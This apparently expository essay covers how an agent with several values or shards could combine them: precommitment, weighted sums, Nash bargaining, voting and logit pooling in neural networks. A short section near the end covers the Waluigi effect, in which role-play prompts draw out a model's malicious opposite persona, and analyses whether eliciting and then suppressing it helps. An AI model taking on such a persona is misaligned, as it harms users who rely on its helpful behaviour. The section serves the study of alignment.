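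But in both experiments, a single choice settled the whole series, so no later self could lapse. A closer test leaves people free to change their minds. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* (2019), a systematic review, describes two experiments in which some participants were only told that their first choice usually predicts their later ones. They became more patient than people who didn't get this hint, but less patient than people whose first choice was binding. Stein and Madden note that in one of these experiments the hint had a significant effect for food but not for money.

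Without the hint, thinking about future choices can weaken self-control. In *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, Khan and Dhar (2007) offered 80 students a free rental of either an undemanding, entertaining film or a more serious one. Among students who expected only one rental, 57.5% chose the entertaining kind, compared with 80% of those who expected to choose again the following week. Khan and Dhar attribute the difference to optimism: people expect to choose the serious film next time and so feel less guilty now. In a separate experiment, people overestimated how virtuous their future choices would be. These findings are compatible with Ainslie's account, in which selves refrain only if they see today's choice as a precedent, but they show that people often don't see it that way.

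Ainslie acknowledges that the theory cannot derive a unique preference from a person's incentives. With an open-ended series, both "wait if I have always waited" and "always take the 50" can sustain themselves, and the outcome depends on what the person believes. Whether this is bargaining is also debatable, because the selves never exchange offers, and a single agent that treats its present choice as evidence about its future choices would follow the same rule.

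### Which of these roles could a simple shard play?

A simple shard could easily be the follower in Fudenberg and Levine's model. A candy-shard that activates at the sight of candy and bids for it doesn't need to remember, forecast or represent that anything is managing it. The leader has to predict what the follower will do and give weight to a result that is not yet in view, so it must be a planner or a large shard that can use the agent's world model. Otherwise, a detour around temptation would have to be a reinforced habit, like walking past the candy store.

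The contest model is harder to apply to shards. A simple shard cannot raise its bid in response to a rival's unless training has made it sensitive to the rival's activity. In Chan's toy model, a shard also loses nothing by having a logit of 5 rather than 2, so nothing would hold its effort at V/4. Regularization does penalize large weights, but it applies to the network as a whole and acts during training rather than while the agent is choosing.

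Shards could meet one of the conditions of Ainslie's game because different contexts put different shards in control, much as different days put different successive selves in control. They would still need a record of past choices and a forecast that depends on the present choice. The shared world model could hold both, but a juice-shard that responds only to the pouch would still take the smaller reward every time. A forecast that the series of larger rewards will be lost might instead activate another shard, which then outbids the juice-shard without any agreement between them.

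## What rules can combine several values into one choice?

An agent with several values needs an aggregation rule, which turns the preferences of those values into one course of action, whether or not the values interact strategically. Economists developed most of these rules for groups of people. Philosophers have since applied them to a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right, treating each theory as a member of a group. The same method works for an agent with several values.

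Suppose a student has one value that favors studying and another that favors company. Plan A is to work alone all weekend, plan B is to visit friends, and plan C is to join a study group that is neither very productive nor much fun. The disagreement point, a weekend wasted on indecision, scores 0 on both values. For the rules that use votes, the value that favors studying has 60% of the voting power.

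| Plan | Study-value | Company-value | Equal weighted sum | Nash product | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 10 | 60% |
| B | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 10 | 40% |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 0% |
| Fair coin flip between A and B | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 30.25 | – |

The weighted sum favors A or B, and a vote favors A. The Nash product favors C, or the coin flip if the student is willing to randomize.

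### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies each value's utility by a weight and adds the results, and the agent picks the plan with the highest total. No choice of weights makes C win. If the study-value has weight w and the company-value has weight 1 − w, A scores 1 + 9w and B scores 10 − 9w. These two scores add up to 11, so the higher one is at least 5.5, while C always scores 5.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, consider this a defect. They find it intuitive that a compromise should win when each extreme plan is barely acceptable to one of the parties, but a weighted sum can select a compromise only in a narrow range of cases. If the study group were worth 6 to each value, it would win only when the study-value's weight was between 44% and 56%. The intuition is less convincing if the choice comes up every weekend, because alternating between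 A and B would give each value an average of 5.5, which is better for both than a study group worth 5.

The main argument for weighted sums is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that the preferences of each party and of the whole satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. It also assumes a Pareto condition, which says that if one option is at least as good as another for every party, it is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is better for some party. Given these assumptions, the whole must rank its options by a weighted sum of the parties' utilities.

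Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that relies on little more than the laws of probability. Applied to the student, it compares two gambles. In one, a coin decides whether the student gets both a good grade and a good evening with friends, or neither. In the other, the coin decides which of the two the student gets. Each value has a 50% chance of satisfaction in both gambles, so the Pareto condition makes the student indifferent between them. If getting neither is worth 0 to the student as a whole, then

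½ × U(both) = ½ × U(grade) + ½ × U(evening),

and U(both) is simply U(grade) + U(evening). When only the grade is at stake, the company-value is indifferent, so the student's overall preferences have to match those of the study-value, up to a fixed weight. The same holds for the evening and the company-value.

The student might prefer the second gamble because it never leaves both values with nothing. Harsanyi's assumptions rule out this preference, as well as any concern for fairness between the values beyond what each one gets.

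Richard Ngo, who models subagents as probability distributions, argues that weighted sums are too inflexible. In his example, Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to the amount they get, and want to merge into an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. The merged agent gives all the cake to whoever has the higher weight, even if the difference is slight. If the weights are equal, every division of the cake is equally good, so a tiny incentive could determine who gets all of it. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cake, but an expected-utility maximizer never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible outcomes, and the loser would have a strong reason to back out.

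Commenters replied that the problem depends on unusual preferences. If Alice's utility is proportional to cake, she should be happy to accept a 50% chance of twice as much. And if one of them is easier to supply with cake, an agent with equal weights has a good reason to supply that person, and both can gain in expectation by agreeing to this before they know who it will be. With diminishing returns, a small change in the weights changes the split only slightly. Suppose there are 12 slices and each person's utility is the square root of the number they get. With equal weights each gets six, and with weights of 51% and 49% Alice gets about 6.2. Ngo answered that such solutions stop working once the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal, for example because the parties cannot trust each other.

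Many of an agent's values probably have diminishing returns. For example, a second pouch of juice is worth less to a baby than the first. The cake example is therefore a weak objection to adding values up in general. The point about trust is a stronger objection, and it is one reason Ngo prefers to think of agents as coalitions.

### The Nash solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the option with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point,

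(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u is each party's utility under an agreement and d is its utility at the disagreement point. If the parties can randomize, this is the only rule that meets four conditions. It never picks an option when another would be better for both parties, and it treats parties in identical positions identically. Changing the zero point or the units of either party's utility makes no difference to the choice. Nor does removing options that the rule would not have chosen.

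*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies a version with unequal weights to a person's moral theories. It raises each theory's gain to the power of the person's credence in that theory, which is how probable they think it is. With weights of 60% and 40%, the student's best option is a lottery that picks A 62% of the time, which is worth 6.6 to the study-value and 4.4 to the company-value.

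In this version, dividing the parties more finely does not change the result. Two identical theories with weights of 30% have the same effect as one with 60%, because x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6. This is useful for shards, whose boundaries are vague. Under a winner-take-all rule, by contrast, splitting the study-value into two shards of 30% each would make the company-value the largest and give it control.

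Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, derives the Nash solution in a different way. A utilitarian maximizes the weighted sum of utilities, while an egalitarian maximizes the utility of whoever is worst off. Both need a scale for comparing utilities. Given a zero point and a weight for each party, there is always a scale on which both favor the same option, the Nash solution. The student's utilities are already on such a scale. A, B and the coin flip tie for the highest weighted sum, and of these three the coin flip gives the worse-off value the most utility.

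The Nash solution depends heavily on the disagreement point. Suppose the student's friends will drop by if they make no plans, so that disagreement is worth 4 to the company-value instead of 0. Plan A is now unacceptable to that value. C scores 5 × 1 = 5 and B scores 1 × 6 = 6, so B beats C even though neither value's ratings of the plans have changed.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that there may be no fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree. For this disagreement point, they consider using the worst available result for each theory, a lottery in which each theory determines the choice with probability equal to the agent's credence in it, or doing nothing. Values that compete for control of behavior may be easier to handle, because the outcome of the competition could serve as the disagreement point. In the contest between two drives over a prize worth 8, that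 outcome was a payoff of 2 each.

Critics also question the condition about removing options. An option that strongly favors one party could act as a bargaining chip, which the party gives up in return for concessions. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution drops this condition and gives each party the same fraction of its greatest possible gain. In the original table, both this solution and the Nash solution select the coin flip. But suppose plan A disappears and a new plan is worth exactly 5.5 to each value. The Nash solution selects the new plan. The study-value can now gain at most 5.5, while the company-value can still gain 10, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution selects a lottery worth about 3.9 to the study-value and 7.1 to the company-value, which is 71% of each value's maximum. It instead guarantees that a party never loses when its own opportunities improve.

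### Should a coin flip beat both of its outcomes?

The coin flip has the highest Nash product in the table even though A and B have the lowest. This violates the independence axiom, which requires that if L is at least as good as M, then a gamble that gives L with some probability and N otherwise is at least as good as the same gamble with M in place of L. Independence is one of the four axioms of expected utility theory, and *On The Independence Axiom* describes the other three as relatively uncontroversial.

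Plans A and B have the same Nash product, so under the axiom, replacing B with A in the coin flip should not lower the score. But a flip between A and A is just plan A, and the score falls from 30.25 to 10. This happens because the rule calculates each value's expected payoff from the gamble before multiplying. A weighted sum satisfies the axiom because a gamble's score is always the average of the scores of its outcomes.

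In a series of posts on "geometric rationality" that begins with *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, Garrabrant accepts this violation and rejects the axiom. The main example is a married couple choosing a city. Alice rates Atlanta at 3 and Boston at 1, while Bob rates Atlanta at 1 and Boston at 4. If they simply have to pick one, they choose Boston, because the product of their ratings is 4 for Boston and 3 for Atlanta. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, which he rates at 10 and Alice at 1, and they must decide where to go if he doesn't. With Boston as the fallback, Bob expects 8.8 and Alice 1, for a product of 8.8. With Atlanta, Bob expects 8.2 and Alice 1.4, for a product of about 11.5. They choose Atlanta, since Bob already does very well if he gets the job.

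Garrabrant argues that this reversal need not leave the couple open to exploitation. If someone offered to switch them to Boston for a penny after the job had fallen through, they would refuse, because they are still following the policy they chose beforehand. That policy remains fair to Alice because of what Bob would have received if things had gone differently. The series suggests that one person could treat their different kinds of preferences in the same way.

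In the comments, one defender of expected utility proposed including the lost job in the description of the outcome, so that "Atlanta after Bob had a good chance at California" differs from "Atlanta". A single utility function can then rank the first above Boston, and the couple no longer violates the axiom. This works, but if descriptions can include how every outcome came about, the axiom rules out very little. Another defender pointed out that both would do better if Bob compensated Alice for moving to Boston. Garrabrant had assumed that they had no efficient way to do this, which seems realistic for values inside one agent, since money can't pass between them.

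A more serious problem is that the student may not be able to stick to the plan. If the coin selects A, the student can still join the study group, and the Nash product is now 25 for C and 10 for A. The same happens if the coin selects B. A student who reconsiders after the flip always ends up with C, so each value gets 5 instead of an expected 5.5.

Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, considers rules that take each person's expected well-being, apply a function that gives more weight to gains at lower levels, and add up the results. The paper proves that any such rule, if it looks only at the options still ahead, can recommend a sequence of choices that leaves everyone with lower expectations than another available sequence. The result applies to maximizing the Nash product, because this is equivalent to maximizing the sum of the logarithms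 of the expected gains, and the logarithm is such a function. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* also uses sequences of choices, but to defend independence itself.

An agent can avoid the problem by judging every later choice from an earlier time, as Garrabrant's couple does. Gustafsson objects that any choice of time seems arbitrary. If each agent judges from the time of its own first decision, two agents following the rule can still make a series of choices that is worse for everyone. Judging from the beginning of time would prevent this, but many people may not have had well-defined expectations then.

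Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have a different objection. The Nash solution can explain why a donor torn between reducing poverty and helping animals wants to split a budget between them. But if each cause's value is proportional to the money it gets, a weighted coin flip for the whole budget is just as good under this rule as a split, and most people who want to split their donations would not consider the two equally good. Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that maximizing expected value across moral theories, which is a weighted sum, is better than bargaining.

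### Majority voting

Voting rules depend only on which options each party prefers. Under plurality voting, the option with the most votes wins, so the study-value's 60% secures plan A and the company-value's 40% has no effect. The study-value would have no reason to accept a compromise, even one worth 9 to both values.

With only two options, plurality is the same as majority rule. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that this is the only rule that always gives a verdict, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets any voter's change of mind break a tie. With three options, majorities can go around in a circle. Suppose three equally powerful values rank eating, playing and sleeping:

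- the first prefers eating to playing and playing to sleeping;
- the second prefers playing to sleeping and sleeping to eating;
- the third prefers sleeping to eating and eating to playing.

Suppose an agent has three values. Two of them favor eating over playing, two favor playing over sleeping, and two favor sleeping over eating. If the agent decided each pair by majority, it would have no best option, and its behavior would depend on which pair it happened to consider.

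Other ways of combining rankings can't avoid such problems entirely. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are three or more options, no rule for producing a coherent overall ranking meets all four conditions listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*. The rule must work for any coherent set of individual preferences and respect unanimous ones. No party may be a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail. The overall comparison of two options may depend only on how the parties compare those two. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Arrow impossibility theorem*, any rule that meets the other conditions must have a dictator. Researchers have derived similar results for agents built from separate modules.

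The last of Arrow's conditions is often called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nash's condition about removing options has the same name but is a different requirement.

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, which leave out how strong each preference is. The study-value ranks A first, C second and B last whether the study group is worth 1.1, 5 or 9.9 to it. The theorem doesn't apply to weighted sums because they use the strengths of preferences, but they require some way to compare those strengths between values.

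### Random ballot and the moral parliament

A random ballot gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. The student would choose A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, so the weaker value also influences the choice. On average, the study-value gets 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 and the company-value gets 4.6. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more options, this kind of lottery is the only rule that never rewards misreporting preferences and always respects unanimous preferences.

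Because a minority always has some chance of winning, the majority has a reason to bargain with it. If the study group were worth 7 to each value, both would do better by voting for it than by leaving the result to chance. At 5 it is good enough for the company-value but not for the study-value, so there is no deal. The drawback is that an option with very little support sometimes wins.

Nick Bostrom first suggested the moral parliament in 2006. In Newberry and Ord's version, each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates trade votes and propose compromises as though one randomly drawn ballot will decide the outcome, but the option with the most votes wins. This keeps the incentive to compromise without the risk that an unpopular option will win.

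In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty of her hundred delegates care only about human welfare and favor the pie, which she would enjoy most. Another thirty care about vertebrates, ten care about all animals and twenty think that eating pork is always wrong. If each theory counts as a party, the pie has the most support, and the linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible. But many delegates strongly object to the pie and a few to the linguine. None strongly object to the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on it.

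The parliament depends on its delegates falsely believing that a lottery will be held. Newberry and Ord admit that real politicians would notice the deception, but say that in a thought experiment one can stipulate that the delegates do not. But subagents that learn from experience would discover, after enough votes, that the largest bloc always wins, and a secure majority would then stop making concessions.

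When the parties are competing for something divisible, the agent can split it in proportion to their weights instead of holding a lottery. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant observe in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. The student could study for 60% of the weekend, although this works well only if neither activity suffers from being interrupted.

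Both bargaining and voting can also give different results depending on how many decisions the agent considers together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also donate $1 million either to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between two moral theories that disagree on both questions. One gives most weight to the donation and the other to the killing. If she treats the decisions separately, both the Nash solution and a random ballot amount to flipping a coin for each, and each theory's expected score is 0 on a scale from −10 to 10. If she considers the decisions together, she can follow each theory on the question to which it gives most weight, and both score 9.

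This is especially difficult for shards, because only those triggered by the current context take part in a decision. A shard active today cannot easily give up something minor in exchange for something major next week. Settling everything at once would require a kind of forecasting that Pope thinks takes far too much computation.

### No common scale

Multiplying all of the study-value's numbers by 10 would not change the preferences they describe, including preferences between gambles. But the equally weighted sums would become 50.5 for A, 10 for B and 27.5 for C, breaking the tie between A and B even though nothing about the student had changed. Garrabrant gives the extreme case of a Cookie Monster who gets a bazillion units of utility from each cookie, so a utilitarian should devote nearly everything to baking for him.

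Harsanyi's theorem does not supply the missing common scale. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk argue that it neither assumes nor implies that different individuals' utilities can be compared. Adding those utilities without weights would make no more sense than adding lengths to masses. The weights convert each individual's utility into the utility of the whole, so someone who already knows the agent's overall preferences can work out the weights, but the weights give no guidance on what those preferences should be.

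A common remedy is to rescale each value's utilities so that they all cover the same range. But then even an option that is worst on every value can affect the result. Suppose the student also considers plan D, dropping out of university, which is worth −90 to the study-value and 0 to the company-value, the lowest score on both. Adding D extends the study-value's range from 9 to 100, so each point on that value's scale counts for much less. After dividing by the ranges, A scores 0.2, B scores 1.01 and C scores 0.55, so B wins easily instead of tying with A. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest calculating the range without any option that is worse than some other option on every value. This would exclude D, but the scale would still change from one decision to the next.

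The Nash product avoids this difficulty, because multiplying one value's gains by 10 multiplies every product by 10 and leaves their order unchanged. Voting avoids it too, because votes do not use utilities. But under these rules, a mild preference counts as much as a desperate one unless the agent considers several issues together, as Jenny could. Even if the student hardly cared about company, the company-value would have as much influence over the weekend as before.

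In a neural network, each part's contribution to the logits can be measured in a common unit. But the size of a contribution shows how strongly the part influences the output, which may be very different from how much the part stands to gain or lose.

### Exaggeration

If a rule counts how strong preferences are, every party has a reason to exaggerate its own. If the company-value claims that visiting friends is worth 20 instead of 10, plan B's equally weighted sum rises from 5.5 to 10.5 and B wins. The study-value can then claim 30 for plan A, and both have a reason to keep raising their claims.

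Inflating every number does not help under the Nash rule, but a party can still gain by misrepresenting how its options compare. The study-value could claim that the study group is worth only 1 to it and visiting friends 0. Without coin flips, the products would then be 10 for A, 0 for B and 5 for C. The study-value would get its favorite plan, worth 10 to it, instead of the study group, worth 5, that it would have got by reporting honestly.

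Rankings leave less room for exaggeration but do not eliminate it. Suppose values for eating, playing and sleeping have 40%, 35% and 25% of the votes. If each votes for its favorite, eating wins. But if the sleep value prefers playing to eating, it does better by voting for playing, which then wins with 60%. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, shows that every rule that picks a single winner without using chance can reward voting against one's true preferences, as long as at least three options can win and no single voter dictates the result.

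The theorem does not apply to the random ballot because the ballot uses chance. If the parties can make deals before voting, however, they can use threats instead of lies to influence the result. The company-value could threaten to vote for dropping out of university. With a 40% chance of dropping out, the study-value would expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−90) = −30, and would rather accept plan B. Carrying out the threat would reduce the company-value's expectation from 4.6 to 0.6, so the threat works only if the study-value believes the company-value would carry it out.

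Newberry and Ord also assume that votes are honest. This is reasonable when one person is working through a moral question and fills in every theory's preferences, but a subagent that pursues its own goals might well misreport its preferences. A simple shard can't lie, because it has no separate opinion to misreport, but training could still inflate its bids by reinforcing larger ones whenever they lead to reward.

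## What happens when the preferences of the parts are added together, as a neural network adds them?

A network that ends in a softmax adds up its parts' contributions to each option's logit, then chooses at random according to the resulting probabilities. This combines a weighted sum with a lottery, so a compromise can have a good chance of being chosen even when it doesn't have the highest score. In a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Lee and colleagues built a mathematical theory of agents on this operation and used it to ask whether an agent's parts do better together than each would alone.

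### Adding logits and averaging probabilities

In this theory, each part is a probability distribution over outcomes. P₁(o) is the probability that part 1 would bring about outcome o if it were in sole control, and its utility for that outcome is log P₁(o). With natural logarithms, an outcome with probability 0.9 has a utility of −0.11, and one with probability 0.01 has a utility of −4.6. Each part also has a weight β. The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1. The whole agent is the logarithmic pool of its parts,

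P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(o) = β₁ log P₁(o) + β₂ log P₂(o) + … − log Z.

A part's log-probabilities are its logits minus a constant, and subtracting a constant from every logit doesn't change the softmax's output. Pooling the distributions therefore gives the same result as taking the weighted average of the parts' logits and applying one softmax.

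Linear pooling instead averages the probabilities themselves. This is equivalent to picking one part at random and letting it decide, as in a random ballot.

The two rules treat compromises differently. Suppose the student's ratings of weekend plans A, B and C are logits. The ratings are 10, 1 and 5 from the study-value, and 1, 10 and 5 from the company-value.

| Plan | Study-value alone | Company-value alone | Logits averaged | Probabilities averaged |
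|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: work alone | 99.3% | 0.01% | 38.4% | 49.7% |
| B: visit friends | 0.01% | 99.3% | 38.4% | 49.7% |
| C: study group | 0.7% | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.7% |

Averaging the logits makes the study group about 35 times as likely as averaging the probabilities does. Each value gives the other's favorite a very low probability, and averaging logits in effect multiplies the probabilities, so both favorites become less likely and the compromise more likely. This involves no exchange of offers or responses between the values.

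The compromise is fragile, however. The study group's average logit is 5, while the other two plans average 5.5, so a student who always took the highest-scoring plan would never join the study group. If all the ratings were ten times as large, the probability of joining it would fall to 0.3%. But if each value rated the study group 6, it would become the most likely plan, at 45%, even though each value alone would choose it less than 2% of the time.

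Under logarithmic pooling, a part with any positive weight can veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero. It can't do this under linear pooling, because the other parts may still give the outcome some probability. A softmax over finite logits never produces an exact zero, so a part of a network can make an outcome very unlikely but can't veto it.

### When does every part gain?

Lee and colleagues measure a part's gain by comparing its expected utility when the pool decides with its expected utility when it acts alone. For part i, the difference is

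Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ).

H is entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly. KL(P‖Pᵢ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under P of log(P/Pᵢ). It is never negative and measures how far the pool departs from the part's own distribution. A part can therefore gain only if the pool is more concentrated than the part's own distribution, by enough to outweigh the divergence.

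In the student's case, both values lose about 4.6. Each was almost certain to get its favorite plan when acting alone, so the compromise is much worse for it than sole control. Sole control is a more demanding standard than the one used in a bargain, where each party compares an agreement with the disagreement point, at which it usually doesn't get its way either.

With only two outcomes, two different parts can never both gain. If part i gives the first outcome probability xᵢ and the pool gives it x, the formula reduces to

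Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) × log(xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ)).

A part gains only when the pool gives its preferred outcome a higher probability than the part does. The pooled probability always lies between the two parts' probabilities, so both parts lose if they prefer opposite outcomes. If they prefer the same outcome, the more moderate part gains and the more extreme part loses. For example, if two equally weighted parts give that outcome probabilities of 60% and 90%, the pool gives it 78.6%, so the first part gains 0.08 and the second loses 0.25.

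Linear pooling can't benefit every part either, with any number of outcomes. A mixture of different distributions has higher entropy than the weighted average of their entropies, because it adds uncertainty about which part will decide. The weighted average of H(Pᵢ) − H(P) is therefore negative. Subtracting the divergences lowers it further, so at least one part loses.

With three outcomes and logarithmic pooling, every part can gain. Suppose both of the student's values now favor the study group but disagree about the second choice:

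| Plan | Study-value | Company-value | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: study group | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.908 |
| A: work alone | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.046 |
| B: visit friends | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.046 |

Each value gains about 0.006, because the pool's entropy is 0.014 lower than the value's own and its divergence from the value is 0.008. The gain arises because the geometric mean of 0.07 and 0.03 is 0.046, less than their ordinary average of 0.05, and most of the missing probability goes to the study group, the plan both values prefer. Linear pooling would leave the study group at 0.90, and each value would lose about 0.017.

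Lee and colleagues prove the general result by giving all the parts the same favorite and each a different second choice that the others consider extremely unlikely. Multiplication nearly eliminates the second choices. If the student's values gave their second choices 10% and their third choices 0.1%, each would gain about 0.13. The construction works for any number of parts and any positive weights, provided the second choices are unlikely enough. If every part gains strictly, any distribution close enough to the pool can also be split into parts that all gain.

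Some groups of values can't all gain from pooling, whatever the weights. Suppose each of three values gives its own favorite plan a probability of 98% and the other two plans 1% each. A value gains only if the pool gives its favorite more than 98%, and the pool can't do this for two plans. At least two of the values must therefore lose.

### Is this gain a benefit?

The comparison assumes that a part acting alone draws at random from its own distribution. In the example where both values gain, the study-value has an expected utility of −0.386 when it acts alone. Choosing the study group every time would raise this to −0.105, an improvement of 0.281, which is about 50 times what it gains from the pool. A part that maximized its expected utility when in control could never gain by sharing control, because no lottery over outcomes is better than getting its favorite outcome for certain.

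However, the measure depends on more than concentration. A pool that put all its probability on working alone would have zero entropy, but the study-value's utility would fall to −2.66. A part gains when the pool puts more probability on outcomes that the part already rates highly. Such a gain indicates compatible preferences, but not that the parts have overcome a conflict or reached an agreement.

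The results also depend on averaging the logits, whereas networks add them. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) combines whole language models by taking the logits of a shared background model and adding each specialist model's difference from them. Suppose the background model gives two tokens equal chances, and two specialists each give the first token 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The odds multiply to 16 to 1, so the combined model gives that token 94%. A logarithmic pool with weights of ½ would average the specialists' logits and leave it at 80%.

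By the formula for two outcomes, each specialist gains about 0.20 from the combination, just because the two agree and their influences reinforce each other. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires non-negative weights that sum to 1, whereas here the specialists each have a weight of 1 and the background model has a weight of −1. So the impossibility result for two outcomes doesn't automatically apply when a network adds logits.

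### Luigi and Waluigi

Training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to elicit the opposite behavior, for example by asking it to play a role. This is called the Waluigi effect, after the villainous counterpart of the video-game character Luigi. Lee and colleagues represent Luigi as a benevolent part of the language model, and study what happens when that part's weight increases while the model's overall behavior stays almost the same.

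They describe each part by its profile, which is its log-probability for each outcome minus the average of those log-probabilities under the pool. A part is anti-aligned with Luigi if its profile has a negative covariance with Luigi's under the pool, and aligned otherwise. The parts themselves stay fixed, and their weights change by amounts that sum to zero. Luigi's weight rises by δ, and the root-mean-square change in the pool's log-probabilities is at most ε. For small changes in the weights, the theorem is

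G ≥ δs² − εs − L,

where s is the root-mean-square size of Luigi's profile. G is the total weight gained by anti-aligned parts and L the total weight lost by aligned parts, with each change multiplied by the size of that part's covariance with Luigi. The exact version adds an error term to ε for the approximation. If the right side is positive, at least one anti-aligned part must gain weight.

For example, suppose Luigi has a weight of 0.4, a Waluigi with exactly the opposite profile has 0.2, and a neutral part that favors no outcome has 0.4. If Luigi's weight rises to 0.5, the model's behavior stays the same if Waluigi's rises to 0.3 and the neutral part's falls to 0.2. But if the model has a second benevolent part with Luigi's profile, that part's weight could fall by 0.1 instead, and Waluigi's would not need to change. Compensation is also unnecessary if training is allowed to change the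 model's behavior enough, which here means ε is at least δs. Lee and colleagues justify the limit on behavior change by noting that fine-tuning often penalizes divergence from the original model.

They also state a special case in which Waluigi is the only anti-aligned part, no aligned part loses weight, and ε plus the error term is less than δs. They conclude that Waluigi's weight must rise. However, these conditions can't all hold when the changes in weight sum to zero. Luigi gains weight and only Waluigi can lose any, so Waluigi would have to lose weight, which would push the pool even further toward Luigi. The conclusion does follow if neutral parts can lose weight, as in the example, or if the total weight isn't fixed.

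A second theorem limits how much a small change of size ε, made by combining the parts' profiles, can reduce the probability of a set of bad outcomes. The largest possible reduction is approximately ε multiplied by a number that measures how well these combinations can separate bad outcomes from the rest. If bad outcomes have a probability of 10%, this number is at most √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. If the existing profiles achieve 0.18 and ε is 0.1, the probability of a bad outcome can fall by at most about 1.8 percentage points.

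Eliciting Waluigi may add a new profile to work with. If the component of this profile that is independent of the old ones contributes 0.24, the combined number is √(0.18² + 0.24²) = 0.3, and the possible reduction rises to 3 points. Lee and colleagues therefore conclude that eliciting Waluigi and then suppressing it can reduce bad behavior more than reinforcing Luigi alone. This works only if the new profile is not a combination of the existing ones and its independent component correlates with the bad outcomes.

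Any new profile that met these conditions would help, whether or not it belonged to a malicious persona. The calculation also leaves out any change in the model's behavior caused by eliciting Waluigi. The calculation is a good argument for having more ways to adjust a model, but a weak one for training it to misbehave first.

### What does a decomposition reveal?

As with the weighted Nash product, splitting one part into several smaller ones need not change the result if the smaller parts divide the original part's weight among them and their pooled distribution matches its own. But a gain for the original part may not be a gain for the smaller ones.

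In the example where both values favor the study group, the study-value could be the logarithmic pool of two smaller values with equal weights. The first gives a probability of 96.1% to the study group, 0.7% to working alone and 3.2% to visiting friends, while the second gives them 55.2%, 42.9% and 1.8%. The study-value as a whole still gains 0.006, but the first smaller value loses 0.24 because it gives working alone a much lower probability than the pool does. The second gains only 0.002. Lee and colleagues prove that any group in which every part gains can be split so that some smaller part loses. Whether all of an agent's shards gain may therefore depend on how someone divides the agent into shards.

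In this theory, the boundaries between parts are almost entirely a matter of choice. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution without zeros can be split into any number of parts, all different from one another and from the whole. The weights can be chosen in advance, as long as at least two are positive. They choose all but one of the parts freely and then solve for the last. With two equal weights, the last part is proportional to P²/Q, where P is the whole distribution and Q is the freely chosen part.

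For example, the student's pool of 0.908, 0.046 and 0.046 could contain an invented value that would choose working alone 60% of the time and each of the other plans 20% of the time. The remaining part would then have to choose the study group 99.7% of the time. The student's behavior stays the same, but the explanation now has two values that conflict sharply instead of two that largely agree.

Requiring every part to gain would exclude this invented pair, since each loses about 0.6, but it wouldn't identify the original pair. Two other values produce the same pool and each gain 0.026. Both give 86.4% to their first choice, 12.0% to their second and 1.6% to their third, but one ranks work second and the other ranks friends second. The requirement usually also excludes parts that are all nearly identical to the pool, because their weighted gains sum to zero to a first approximation, though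 the symmetrical values in these examples are an exception.

A decomposition alone is therefore no evidence that an agent contains those parts. Lee and colleagues describe their analysis as a theoretical baseline and do not claim to have identified mechanisms in any particular model. The parts need not correspond to circuits or be understandable to people, and names such as "Luigi" are only convenient labels for components of the probability model.

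Researchers can reduce this freedom by starting with a real network's components. In *When Do Transformer Components Compose?*, Ren, Lee and Kondor divided the components of three language models into groups and checked whether any group lost by the same measure. Random divisions without a losing group were common in Llama 3.1 8B, rare in Pythia 1.4B and absent in Gemma 2 2B. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates, found such a division in all but one of the settings tested on the trained models. When the researchers scrambled the models' parameters, both methods largely stopped finding such divisions. The measure therefore detects something that training produces, but Ren and colleagues leave open whether this is a structure of subagents or a more general kind of coherence.

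Even with real components, the final sum doesn't show how each contribution came about. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each component adds its output to a running total that later components read. The logits come from this total, but what a later component adds can depend in complicated ways on what earlier ones added. Khandelwal and Pavlick, in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found that when a question requires two steps of factual recall, models sometimes compute the answer to the first step on the way to the second. To name the capital of the country where an author was born, for example, a model might first work out the country. Removing that computation would also change what later components add.

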